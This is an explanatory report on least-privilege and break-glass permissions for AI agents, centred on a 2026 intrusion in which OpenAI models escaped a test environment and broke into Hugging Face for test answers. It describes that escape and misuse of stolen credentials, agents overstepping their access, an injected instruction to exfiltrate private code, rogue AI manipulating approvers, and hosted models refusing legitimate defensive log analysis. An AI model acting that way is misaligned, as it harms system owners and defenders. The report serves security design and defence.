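# Least-privilege permissions for AI agents and emergency access for defense

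## What an AI agent's permissions are and what defense may ask of them

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions over many steps, using tools, credentials and network access. Organizations use agents to write software, answer customers and maintain computer systems. Restricting what each agent can access limits the damage it can do if it goes wrong. The same restrictions apply during an attack, when the agents might be useful to defenders.

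Suppose a company runs a coding agent that can read and write one repository, which holds the source code for a single product, and can reach nothing else. The company's security incident responders learn that an intruder has stolen credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that people and programs use to prove who they are) and has been using them for days. Somebody has to search the logs of every server for traces of the intruder and revoke the stolen credentials before the intruder uses them again. The coding agent reads text faster than the whole team together, so the responders would like to use it. Doing so would be repurposing, which means giving agents deployed for other work a defensive task and the access it needs.

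The two jobs carry different risks. An agent that reads logs may see data it shouldn't, such as customers' names, but it doesn't change the servers. An agent that revokes credentials does change them, and if it revokes the wrong credentials, it locks out the company's own staff during the attack. In its advice on securing AI agents, Microsoft recommends separate roles for gathering evidence and for repair, with extra approval for deletions and privilege changes.

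### Least privilege and the second key

The rule that confines the agent to its repository is called least privilege. It is one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, for controlling what programs and users can do with stored information. Under it, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or an error. They added that when somebody misuses a privilege, investigators need to examine only the few programs that held it. In the example, the responders can rule out the coding agent for every server it could not reach.

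Least privilege goes together with what Saltzer and Schroeder called fail-safe defaults, which deny access unless there is a reason to grant it. They preferred this approach because a mistake in a rule that grants access tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon notices, whereas a mistake in a rule that excludes people tends to let them in, which may go unnoticed. Refusal is the better way to fail in ordinary use, but during an attack it also has a drawback, because the person refused may be a responder with no time to get the mistake corrected.

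People often confuse their principle of separation of privilege with least privilege. It holds that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one. The owner can give the keys to different people, programs or organizations, so that no single accident, deception or betrayal is enough to open the lock. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way, as does the firing of a nuclear weapon in their example. Least privilege limits how much a key opens, while separation of privilege determines how many parties must turn a key. Emergency access lets a key open more, so it has to rely more on requiring several parties.

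Least privilege is relative to an agent's job. A coding agent may read server logs once its job requires it, but it may not hold that access beforehand. When an attack begins, the job changes, and somebody must decide that it has changed and how much access the new job needs. In a companion to the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of AI safety research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say that an agent's access should follow its current task and context, and that any increase should need explicit authorization. An agent should not inherit wider access from whatever its deployers granted it at the start.

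Saltzer and Schroeder had already warned that changes of this kind complicate protection, especially when running programs can request them. They pointed out that to find out whether a person can read a file, one must also check whether he can change the list of people who may read it, whether he can change the rule about who may change that list, and so on. By that reasoning, an agent's permissions include whatever it could get somebody to grant it, such as access through an emergency route that nobody has switched on.

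### Three limits on what an agent can do

When responders complain that an agent "isn't allowed" to help, they may mean that it lacks technical access, that model safeguards block the work, or that it lacks legal authority. Technical access consists of the credentials the agent holds, the tools it can call, and the networks it can connect to. Model safeguards are refusals and filters that stop a model from doing certain work, regardless of its access. Legal authority is the right to act on a system, and it comes from whoever owns or is responsible for the system.

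Removing one of these limits leaves the others in place. Suppose the company gives the coding agent credentials to read every log and revoke any token. The model may still decline to analyze the intruder's malicious code when the agent finds it in a log, because a defender's request to explain an attack can look much like an attacker's. Fortune (2026) reported that responders at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, met this obstacle during an intrusion in July 2026. Some of the logs may also be on a supplier's servers, which the company cannot authorize anyone to search, whatever credentials the agent has.

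If the company instead switches to a model without such refusals, the new model will analyze anything it receives, but it receives only the contents of one repository. If the supplier telephones and consents to a search of its servers, that settles the legal question for those servers, but the agent still has no credentials for them and may still refuse the work. In practice, the company's administrators control the agent's credentials, the model's developer controls its refusals, and the system's owner decides whether to consent, so a responder who has persuaded one of them must still contact the other two.

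Technical access and authority are easy to confuse because they usually coincide. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes an AI system's affordances, or what it can technically access, from its permissions, or what it is authorized to do with that access. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, similarly note that an agent may hold a valid token but lack the delegated authority for a particular request. They connect this with the confused deputy, an old problem in computer security in which an intermediary uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none.

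Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads an email inbox, where messages may contain instructions from a stranger. Server logs have the same weakness, since an intruder's activity leaves text in them and the intruder chooses some of that text. An agent that reads the logs and can also revoke credentials might therefore revoke the ones the intruder wants gone. The servers would accept the order because the agent's token would be genuine. This is why Surapani and colleagues want the system to check whose authority the agent is using, and for what task, at every tool call instead of once, when the agent receives its credential. They reviewed 89 sources and proposed an architecture. They list enforcement at the moment of action among the main gaps that remain, so a company cannot assume that the products it buys will make this check.

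### Break-glass access

Emergency access, or break-glass access, is access beyond the normal rules that somebody opens in an emergency and that others can log and review. Latulipe, Quandt and colleagues (2018), in *Insights Into Older Adult Patient Concerns Around the Caregiver Proxy Portal Use*, trace the name to the glass around a fire alarm. The comparison fits well because breaking the glass takes a second, needs nobody's consent, and is obvious to everyone afterwards.

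Hospitals have long used emergency access. Patients want their records private, but in a life-threatening emergency most would want the people treating them to see the records. So the system lets specified people in and keeps track of who looked at what and when. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* gives the usual conditions: the clinician must state a justification, the system logs the access automatically, and somebody reviews it later. US health privacy rules require an emergency access procedure as part of access control, according to the University at Buffalo's *Emergency Access Procedure Policy (UBIT HIPAA)*. An earlier form of the stated justification appears in Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, which defines a "prescript" as a rule that a person must follow before getting access. Its purpose is to make that person consider whether the access is necessary, which discourages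 abuse.

Break-glass access moves most of the checking from before the access to after it. That works when emergencies are few. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which 12,298 health workers, about 45% of the users, opened roughly half of 100,000 patient records by authorizing themselves. It seems unlikely that so many of these were real emergencies. The everyday permissions were probably too narrow for everyday care, so staff used emergency access for routine work. A reviewer who faces tens of thousands of such entries has little chance of finding the few that matter.

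Cloud administrators use the same term in a slightly different sense, for accounts kept for times when the normal administrators cannot get in. Microsoft advises customers of Entra, its identity and sign-in service, to keep at least two such accounts in case, for example, a telephone outage stops the administrators' sign-in codes or the last administrator leaves the company. These accounts permanently hold the highest administrative role. Microsoft also recommends an alert at every use, a review afterwards and a drill at least every 90 days. An earlier white paper, the Joint NEMA/COCIR/JIRA Security and Privacy Committee's *Break-Glass* (2004), addresses a similar problem with medical devices and information systems, where normal authentication fails but the operator still needs the machine.

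In these cases, the access system has failed and locked out an authorized person. The coding agent's case is closer to that of the clinician with an unconscious patient. The access system works, but the person or agent lacks permission because nobody foresaw the need. Advice written for system failures therefore only partly applies. Microsoft tells customers to exempt emergency accounts from any policy that could block their sign-in, which is sensible when the sign-in system is failing but considerably riskier when an intruder is moving between systems.

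In a hospital, the doctor who breaks the glass also reads the record, but a human responder might break the glass so that an AI agent can use the emergency access. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a design for controlling what agents change in live systems, reserves the emergency path for certified human operators. An operator signs an override, and the software checks the signature against administrative keys and makes the change only if a separate emergency policy authorizes it. Agents never receive the credentials for the override. The design clearly establishes who may break the glass, but it doesn't then give agents the wider access that the responders in the example are asking for.

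### Too much access and too little

An organization that sets permissions for its agents can give an agent too much access, so that the damage is large when the agent goes wrong. It can also give its defenders too little access, so that an attack continues while agents that could have helped go unused.

Excessive access usually builds up in small steps. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad read role because its first task is only to look. When the team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, they grant wider access than necessary without rethinking the role. Access to email, files, tickets and code may look harmless in each system, but the combination allows actions that nobody authorized as a whole. Temporary access also becomes permanent if it has no expiry date.

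Some of this excess comes from fear of having too little access. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) reports a common argument for standing access, meaning access that someone holds all the time: a few people must be able to act immediately in an outage or an attack. The paper replies that intruders benefit from accounts with such access, and cites a breach at Microsoft in which the attacker used one. It proposes emergency accounts that can only request temporary access, with several approvers and automatic shutdown. Microsoft's guidance instead recommends giving emergency accounts a permanently active role, because the activation step can fail. If every administrator needs approval and no approver is left, nobody can ever get in. Both risks are real, but neither source gives figures on how often these failures happen.

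If a company has three days of real emergency in a year, standing access meant for those days can be misused on all 365. Prepared emergency access, which the company defines, approves and tests in advance but leaves switched off until somebody activates it, cuts the exposure to three days, less than a hundredth as many. This reduces the risk, but by less than the count of days suggests, because those are the days when an intruder is most likely to be inside, perhaps with influence over the agents that are about to receive more access.

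### What changes with a rogue AI

A rogue AI is an AI system acting against the intentions of those responsible for it, either because it is misaligned (its training left it with aims they did not want) or because somebody hijacked it. It may be the intruder or the agent that responders hoped to use. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank what AI security most needs. Permission frameworks for agents ranked third in importance, and threat models for AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure ranked fifth in cost-effectiveness. These rankings are opinions, and the paper discloses that one author co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents.

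The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary on the Hugging Face intrusion, argues that the operator's speed and autonomy were new but its moves were not. It recommends the familiar remedies of least privilege, short-lived credentials, and monitoring of machine accounts. These seem right for everyday permissions, but speed is a large part of the problem with emergency access. Review after the fact restrains a clinician because she acts slowly and can lose her job. An agent can finish before the reviewer has opened the log, and it has no job to lose. Requiring approval first also carries a risk, because an approval that takes an hour gives a fast attacker another hour to act.

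The Playbook advises anyone who approves permissions to plan for the risk that a highly capable AI system will manipulate poorly informed people into granting more. An emergency makes such manipulation easier because the approver is in a hurry, and much of what she knows about the attack may have come from the agents asking for access.

A second approver helps against deceptive requests only if it can catch some that deceive the first. Suppose each approver wrongly approves a deceptive request one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both approve it one time in a hundred. If they are two copies of the same model, a request that deceives one will probably deceive the other, and the figure stays close to one in ten. The same problem applies to defending agents. If the fault or attacker that affects a system also affects the agents sent to protect it, which is called shared compromise,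 emergency access gives more power to compromised agents.

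## What the Hugging Face responders had and lacked in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, and the company's responders used their own AI agents to work out what the models had done. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit software flaws. Without human direction, they escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's production systems to look for the answers to the test. Roughly 700 agents took part, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

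Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew whose models had attacked it, and a longer technical timeline on July 27. Both give the victim's view. OpenAI, the other party, published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) in August after its own investigation, and its account agrees with Hugging Face's on the main steps.

### Four and a half days

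Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions, according to the summary of the timeline reprinted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The actions ran from the early hours of July 9 to the afternoon of July 13. The models spent roughly two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to a passage of the timeline that skybrian posted to a discussion site in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. They spent the rest getting out of OpenAI's environment and setting up a base on a third company's machines.

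The intruder's daily actions ranged from 1,130 on the last day to 7,677 on Saturday, July 11, or more than five a minute around the clock, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed. A failed attempt hardly slowed the intruder, but it left another trace for the defenders to read.

The responders could do most of what they needed inside their own systems. They cut the intruder's network access, closed the flaws it had used to get in, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the servers it had taken. Hugging Face owned these systems and its staff could administer them, so a lack of legal authority or technical access does not seem to have delayed the response.

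Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*. That report summarizes the *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, produced for security chiefs with help from Hugging Face. The intruder had scattered code from its test across the servers, and the responders struggled to tell this code from rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence, so they rebuilt whatever they were unsure about. Rebuilding works even before anyone has finished the analysis, but it is expensive and requires clean copies to rebuild from.

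### Credentials that opened too much

The intruder got in through flaws in the software that processes datasets, and how far it went from there depended largely on credentials. By the evening of July 11, as noze recounts, it had full control of one server and had joined it to the company's internal network. At 22:43 UTC it used a stolen credential that gave it administrator rights over several clusters, which are groups of servers managed together. The credential belonged to a connector that the clusters shared, and a setup mistake had put the connector's account in the most privileged group. Another key, tagged for automated software work, let the intruder reach a network of 181 devices. A further credential allowed it to write to Hugging Face's source code, although a later review found no unauthorized changes there.

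This was a failure of least privilege in the accounts of ordinary software. A narrower account for the connector would not have kept the intruder out, because the intruder had taken its first server almost three hours earlier. The intruder would have had to find another way into the other clusters, though it might have found one. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." A system that tries thousands of paths is much more likely to come across a badly configured connector than a person breaking in over a weekend is.

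The incident is therefore evidence for tighter limits on technical access. The SANS Internet Storm Center commentary agrees, because the intruder relied mostly on exposed service credentials once it could run code. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work*, from a company that sells threat intelligence, accepts that least privilege is essential but questions whether it is enough, because large organizations keep accumulating exceptions that look reasonable one at a time, and an AI intruder can try them all before a human team sees how they fit together. If that is right, defenders also have to recognize a combination of exceptions while an intruder is still assembling it.

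### Signals that woke nobody in time

Hugging Face's detection system uses a language model to separate real security signals from the daily noise. In its disclosure, the company credits the correlation of those signals with exposing the attack. But according to noze's summary of the later timeline, several layers of monitoring produced signals, nothing raised their priority as it should have, and the signals were not connected while the attack was running.

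The two accounts are consistent if the system connected the signals, but too late or at too low a priority to call anyone in. Hugging Face's list of repairs also suggests this, since it includes better alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. By noze's daily counts, about two thirds of the recorded actions fell on the Saturday and Sunday.

Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem, explains in an article for SANS, a security training organization, that the early probes were individually too weak to cross the threshold for escalation. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* includes a passage in which Hugging Face says that its staff had to connect thousands of weak signals across several systems, and that the path that worked was hidden among thousands that had failed.

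Hugging Face lacked a reliable rule for turning many weak signals into one strong alarm. Its detection system had the data it needed, its model did not refuse to read them, and the company had the legal authority to do so. Wider permissions for its agents would not have supplied the missing rule. Emergency access and an agent that does days of work in hours would not have helped at that stage either, because somebody has to know there is an emergency before using them.

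Lowering the threshold would wake people for false alarms, which they would learn to ignore. Lee and his co-authors recommend decoys instead: fake credentials, accounts and servers that no legitimate user has any reason to touch. A single use of one strongly suggests an intrusion. Lee says AI agents also have trouble telling decoys from real targets, so decoys would slow an intruder down. He cautions readers to discount his enthusiasm for a paper he helped write, and Hugging Face's experience supports the paper's diagnosis of the problem more strongly than its recommendation of decoys.

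### Models that refused the evidence

The responders wanted AI agents to put a log of more than 17,000 events in order, list the credentials that the intruder had touched and separate real damage from false leads. They first tried hosted models, which run on a provider's machines and are reached over the internet. Analyzing the attack meant sending these models material from it, including the intruder's commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because, in Hugging Face's view, they could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. Based on the timeline, noze identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable, both made by the AI company Anthropic.

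The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai publishes the model itself, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. Hugging Face ran a compressed version on its own machines, and says its agents took hours to finish an analysis that would usually take days. That is the company's own estimate, but the task does suit a machine. The intruder had encoded much of its traffic, and an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the responders recovered after reproducing the intruder's key. Any secret they missed might have been a working credential that nobody knew to revoke, which may be one reason the company also began replacing secrets more widely as a precaution.

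These refusals came from model safeguards, so wider credentials on Hugging Face's systems would not have helped. Lawfare explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards and Anthropic offered Mythos only to a select group of cyber defenders. With a Mythos account, the responders might have got the analysis that Fable refused to provide.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, so that refusals cannot lock them out and the attacker's data, along with any credentials in it, stays inside the company. Keeping the data inside would matter even if the hosted models had not refused. Lee draws the same conclusion: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." A request for an exception depends on someone at another company answering it, possibly outside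 working hours.

### What people made of the refusals, and how the providers replied

Hugging Face added that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models and that it was passing its feedback to the providers. Others went further. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that the guardrails had impaired defensive security and that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without difficulty. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that defenders cannot have tools that refuse to examine malicious code in the middle of an incident. His co-founder Thomas Wolf wanted defenders to have wide access to nearly the best tools "within hours or even minutes," in a post quoted in NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking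 event on its AI models gone rogue*. Delangue and Wolf know what happened better than outsiders do, but their business is built on open models and benefits from the story.

Sacks's argument depends on what the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did, which was to read logs and decode files. This doesn't show that it could have carried out the attack, which took a more capable model and previously undiscovered flaws. If analyzing an attack takes less skill than inventing one, refusing log analysis can be pointless because open models can do it, while refusing to help with attacks still denies attackers something they cannot get elsewhere. Providers could then relax their limits on log analysis and keep those on attacks, but only if they can tell the two kinds of request apart, which they evidently could not do in July.

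The providers also had a reason to be strict. In June, according to Forlini, the US government used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards on cyber tasks. The government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its own safeguards. A provider in that position risks more by wrongly allowing a request than by wrongly refusing one, because no regulator acts on behalf of the responder it turns away.

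No provider appears to have explained publicly why its models refused the responders' requests or whether they would do so again. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access program, one of the existing schemes that give verified defenders models with fewer restrictions, and urged other defenders to apply. Neither that announcement nor its August account discusses the blocked requests. Anthropic responded to the incident by reviewing its own cybersecurity evaluations and found that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' real systems.

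Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, argued that no leading provider offers responders a verified way around the safeguards, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. Access programs exist, so her claim is too strong in general, but it describes Hugging Face's position fairly well because OpenAI admitted the company to its program only after the attack.

### Whether limits favored the attacker

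Hugging Face reported that the attacker was bound by no usage policy, while the safeguards on hosted models blocked the forensic work. The contrast was real, but OpenAI's models attacked with few refusals because the company had reduced their safeguards for the test. The incident therefore does not prove that limits on AI help attackers, who ignore them, and hurt defenders, who obey them, although Hugging Face's description encourages that reading. A criminal might get the same result with an open-weight model or by tricking a hosted one, but this incident is not an example of either.

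Some evidence also suggests that limits would have restrained this attacker. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models compromised infrastructure during the same test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses. This is the company's measurement of its own product. These protections are different from the filters that obstructed Hugging Face, but they also limit a model's behavior, and their absence in July helped the attacker.

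The harm from the refusals is harder to establish than the reactions suggest. The disclosure gives no figure for the time between the first refusal and the first useful result from GLM-5.2. In the summary that Schneier reprints, Hugging Face says that it retrieved some of the intruder's logs from the base outside its network while it was acting to stop the intrusion, and used them to reconstruct the attack. The responders therefore probably could not begin the full analysis until they were already pushing the intruder out. If so, the refusals delayed the cleanup and the responders' understanding of the attack, but may not have given the intruder much more time inside. The same refusals would do far more harm in an attack where the defenders had to read the logs to find the intruder at all.

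The attacker and the defender were also both unusual. The intruder was after test answers, and the only customer content it opened was five datasets that seem to contain them. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the timeline, told Fortune that the agent had made every destructive call to the cloud service as a simulation. An attacker intent on destruction would have left less time to find a second model. Hugging Face works with open models every day and had the staff and machines to run one at short notice. A hospital that met the same refusal on the same weekend might have had nothing to switch to. This one incident could therefore easily understate the harm refusals cause elsewhere, but it gives no way to estimate by how much.

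Hugging Face's disclosure describes agents that detected and analyzed the attack. It doesn't mention any that revoked credentials or rebuilt servers, or any that the company reassigned from other work and gave wider access for the emergency. The incident is therefore good evidence that agents can help during an attack by reading logs, but it provides very little evidence on whether to let them change anything.

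The post-mortem nonetheless leads to that question. It recommends that companies treat each AI agent as an insider with privileges and firm limits, name a human owner for it, and authorize people in advance to shut it down. It also recommends that defenders respond at close to machine speed, using coding agents among other tools. To do both, a company must know which defensive tasks its agents can carry out with their everyday permissions, perhaps including log analysis, and which would require more.

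## Setting everyday permissions from a list of defensive tasks

A company can set its agents' everyday permissions by listing the tasks that defenders perform during an attack and the smallest access each task requires. It can then decide whether to grant that access every day or only in emergencies by asking whether somebody can undo the action and what a rogue AI would do with the same access.

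Companies have usually granted access by role rather than by task, because nobody had time to reset a person's permissions for each one. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the work, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026). The paper argues that no agent, however capable, can misuse a credential it never received. That is true only if the agent also cannot get the credential some other way, and the intruder at Hugging Face made much of its progress with credentials that nobody had given it.

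### Six defensive tasks

| Task | Smallest access | Can somebody undo it? | Harm if the agent is rogue | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert triage | Read alerts, raise their priority | Yes | Sends responders after false alarms and stays silent about the real one | Everyday permissions |
| Reading logs | Read | Not once data has leaked | Learns secrets and what the defenders know | Everyday permissions for one product's logs, emergency access for every server's |
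| Isolating a machine | Write, to network rules | Yes, by reconnecting it | Cuts off a server that everyone depends on | Emergency access |
| Revoking credentials | Write, to the sign-in system | Yes after a suspension, no after destruction | Locks out staff and spares the intruder | Emergency access to suspend, humans only to destroy |
| Patching | Write, to a proposed change | Usually, by restoring the old version | Adds a back door | Everyday permissions to propose, humans only to approve and install |
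| Rebuilding or deleting | Write, with administrator rights | Not if data or evidence is lost | Destroys data and the traces of what it did | Humans only |

The last column is a judgment, and a company with different systems might classify a row differently. Much of the sorting depends on whether an action can be undone. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for agents that work in a security team, lets the agent act alone only when it can undo the action, such as ending a live session. Wiping data or destroying a credential requires a human. The agent must also write a script to reverse each action it proposes, so that an analyst can undo the action with one click.

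*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which covers agents that manage server clusters, sets similar limits on live systems. Agents can read freely and propose patches for a human to merge. They need approval for any change, and the system blocks all deletions. On development systems, where mistakes do less harm, the same agents make most changes without asking.

An action that can be undone may still do serious harm while it lasts, so isolating a machine belongs under emergency access even though reconnecting it is easy. For example, an agent might isolate the only working DNS server, which other machines need to find each other by name. SENTINEL-RL guards against this by first trying each step on a simulated copy of the network. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes agents that repair large networks, with limits on how often an agent can act and how many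 devices it can affect at once. Such limits may slow a responder down, but a limit of two machines at a time would also prevent a rogue AI from disconnecting the whole company within a minute.

Deciding whether agents should need approval to read is harder than these designs suggest, because reading can expose passwords and a leak can't be undone. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* lets agents read automatically, even in live systems, and *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, lets its coding agents read logs without approval so that diagnosis stays fast. But logs can contain secrets, and some of those in the Hugging Face logs may still have worked.

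*PegasusAI Studio* is stricter about write access. Its agents must ask before writing outside the user's project folders, because such a write could change their own permission settings. Every row of the table should include this restriction.

### Turning the table into limits

The agent's instructions don't enforce these permissions, because someone can persuade the model to ignore them. In guidance that Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarizes, Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute write, "The model is never the control." Surapani and colleagues accept that training can make a model propose fewer unauthorized actions, but they want a separate program to decide whether each action is allowed. Such a program can limit an agent at several levels. Suppose the agent's task is to find where a stolen token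 appears in the payment server's logs from the past five days.

The coarsest limit is on which tools an agent can call. For example, the software that runs the agent offers it only a log-search tool, and the server behind the tools refuses calls to any others. This does little to limit what each allowed tool can do. One common type of GitHub token gives an agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository that its user can access.

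A gateway between the agent and the company's systems can also check each call and refuse it unless a rule allows it. Rittenhouse and Johnson consider this the most important pattern in agent security. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, the gateway holds any call that needs approval and shows a human the exact request and a preview of its effect. The approval covers that one call and then expires, so the agent can't reuse it.

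Limits on arguments, the details that the agent fills in when it calls a tool, narrow permissions further. A small program wrapped around the search tool can restrict searches to the payment server and the past five days. A similar program can restrict a revocation tool to credentials on a list that somebody has checked. Surapani and colleagues warn that a call can satisfy every such rule and still defeat the purpose of the task. For example, an email may go to a permitted address but contain customer data from another job.

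Limits on returned data apply after the search has run. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend filtering results before they reach the model, using the access rules that already apply to the person the agent works for. For logs, the database or search service could replace each secret with a label, so that the agent can follow a stolen token without being able to use it. But a filter that relies on ordinary search would miss secrets the intruder has encoded, just as the log searches at Hugging Face did.

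An agent may hand part of its work to sub-agents. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called CapScope, which derives a limit for the whole task from trusted input and then gives each sub-agent its own permissions. CapScope keeps these permissions outside the models' text so that no model can rewrite them, and checks every tool call against the permissions of the sub-agent that made it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the limits also have to survive retries and revocation. If the main agent loses access to the payment server, a sub-agent that retries its search an hour later should lose that access too.

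These levels don't replace one another. *aiAuthZ* (2026) compares three configurations on nine attack cases. The paper's own design, which checks both the arguments and who sent each message, blocked all nine. Argument rules alone blocked four, and tokens that only record who delegated what to whom blocked none. The author rebuilt the two rival designs for the comparison and notes that delegation tokens were never meant to work alone, so the scores don't rank the products, but they do show that a company buying only one of these limits may leave most of the attacks open.

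Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to place the checking program. A check close to the model can take the task into account but is easier to bypass, while a check close to the server is hard to bypass but can often verify only that the credential is valid. The check near the server seems more important for isolating machines and revoking credentials, because bypassing a check on those actions does the most damage.

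### Elastic least privilege

Fixed permissions suit a job whose needs don't change, but an agent that only needs to read code at first may need to write it ten minutes later. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes permissions that expand when a task needs more access and then return to their previous level.

An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions that don't count against its budget. Its owner sets an envelope, the most the agent can obtain without a change of policy. The organization's security team sets a ceiling, which the agent can't exceed whatever its budget. In this design, the ceiling is a list of combinations that an agent must never hold. The main one, which comes from Meta's "Rule of Two," is untrusted input, sensitive data and the ability to send data out or change something. The list can also include single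 actions, such as deleting a repository.

After an agent reads private data, the system treats its session as containing sensitive data until it discards everything the agent has read, even if the agent's access ends sooner. Otherwise an agent could read a secret, give up its access, and then ask for a permission that lets it send the secret out.

Between the baseline and the ceiling, the agent pays for each extra permission out of a budget, for every minute it holds it. The cost per minute is

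s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

where each w is the power of one extra permission: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Each h starts at 1 and grows with the number of recent requests, so a burst of requests becomes expensive. The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. It equals 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the combination that the session already contains. With one of the three properties s is 1.5, with two it is 3, and the program refuses the third.

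Every extra permission also expires, in the paper's example after at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. The agent can return a permission early so that it no longer draws on the budget. If the budget runs out, the program that issues the credentials withdraws everything above the baseline. The agent sees how much each tool would draw from the budget before choosing one, how much its unused permissions are drawing, and why the program refused a request.

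In the example, a coding agent has a budget of 600 units that refills by 5 a minute. It has to fix a failing build in a public repository, and it already reads the repository's public issues, which are untrusted input. Reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. The agent reads for six minutes, adds write access for another six at about 14 units a minute, and then releases both permissions. This uses 93 units in total, whereas holding both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240.

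In the next task, the agent reads an issue that contains a hidden instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. It requests access to one private repository a minute. After eight, its remaining budget is too small for a ninth, and the owner receives a single request for 22 private repositories while the agent is supposed to be summarizing public issues. The budget runs out soon afterwards, and the agent loses access to all eight. It also tries twice to publish, and the ceiling blocks both attempts, the second after the agent has lost access to the private code.

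Parkinson and colleagues derive a limit that holds whatever the model does. Over any period, the extra authority an agent holds, weighted by power and added up over time, cannot exceed its starting budget plus the refill and any credit the owner approves. With a full budget and no extra credit, the limit for an hour is 600 + 60 × 5 = 900 units, or at most 15 extra read permissions held throughout. Withdrawing permissions takes a moment in practice, so the true limit is slightly higher.

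The limit restricts exposure, but a leak can take seconds. The paper therefore puts any authority whose misuse can't be undone under the ceiling or requires approval for each use. It also assumes that the agent can act only through the program that issues credentials, which would be false if a tool contained a forgotten key.

### Whether an agent will weigh the cost

The example comes from a short simulation whose settings were chosen to make the behavior visible, so it isn't evidence that real agents would economize. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested that part of the idea on eight models. They used a benchmark of 544 scenarios from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026). Each scenario offers six tools that can do the job, three of which have more power than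 it needs. The first call to each of the other three fails with a temporary error, and a second call works.

Yang and colleagues found that six of eleven models used an overpowered tool before trying all the narrow ones in more than 30% of scenarios. When Parkinson and colleagues later added a label with each tool's power and cost, the rate fell for every model whose rate was not already low. For Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, it fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. But in most of the runs where the label prevented this early use, the model still ended up using an overpowered tool after trying each narrow tool once. The share of scenarios it completed without any overpowered tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%.

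Adding an instruction to prefer least privilege and retry at the same level raised that share to 51.1%. So the label mostly changed the order in which models tried their tools, and the instruction had more effect on the outcome. Even in the best condition, five of the eight models completed fewer than a third of the scenarios without an overpowered tool. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to draft the labels but tested the older Sonnet 4.6, so newer models may do better.

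The effect of tool failures is the most worrying result for defenders. On two smaller Qwen models, the rate was between 6% and 8% when every tool worked and about 57% and 63% when the narrow tools failed at first. Tools often fail during an attack because intruders break things and responders shut things down. Yang and colleagues also found some of the highest rates in server administration tasks, which responders would want an agent to do.

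Caution can also leave tasks unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never used an overpowered tool too early, but it finished only 19.9% of the scenarios without extra instructions. It usually tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. That is workable only if a responder is available to read the report.

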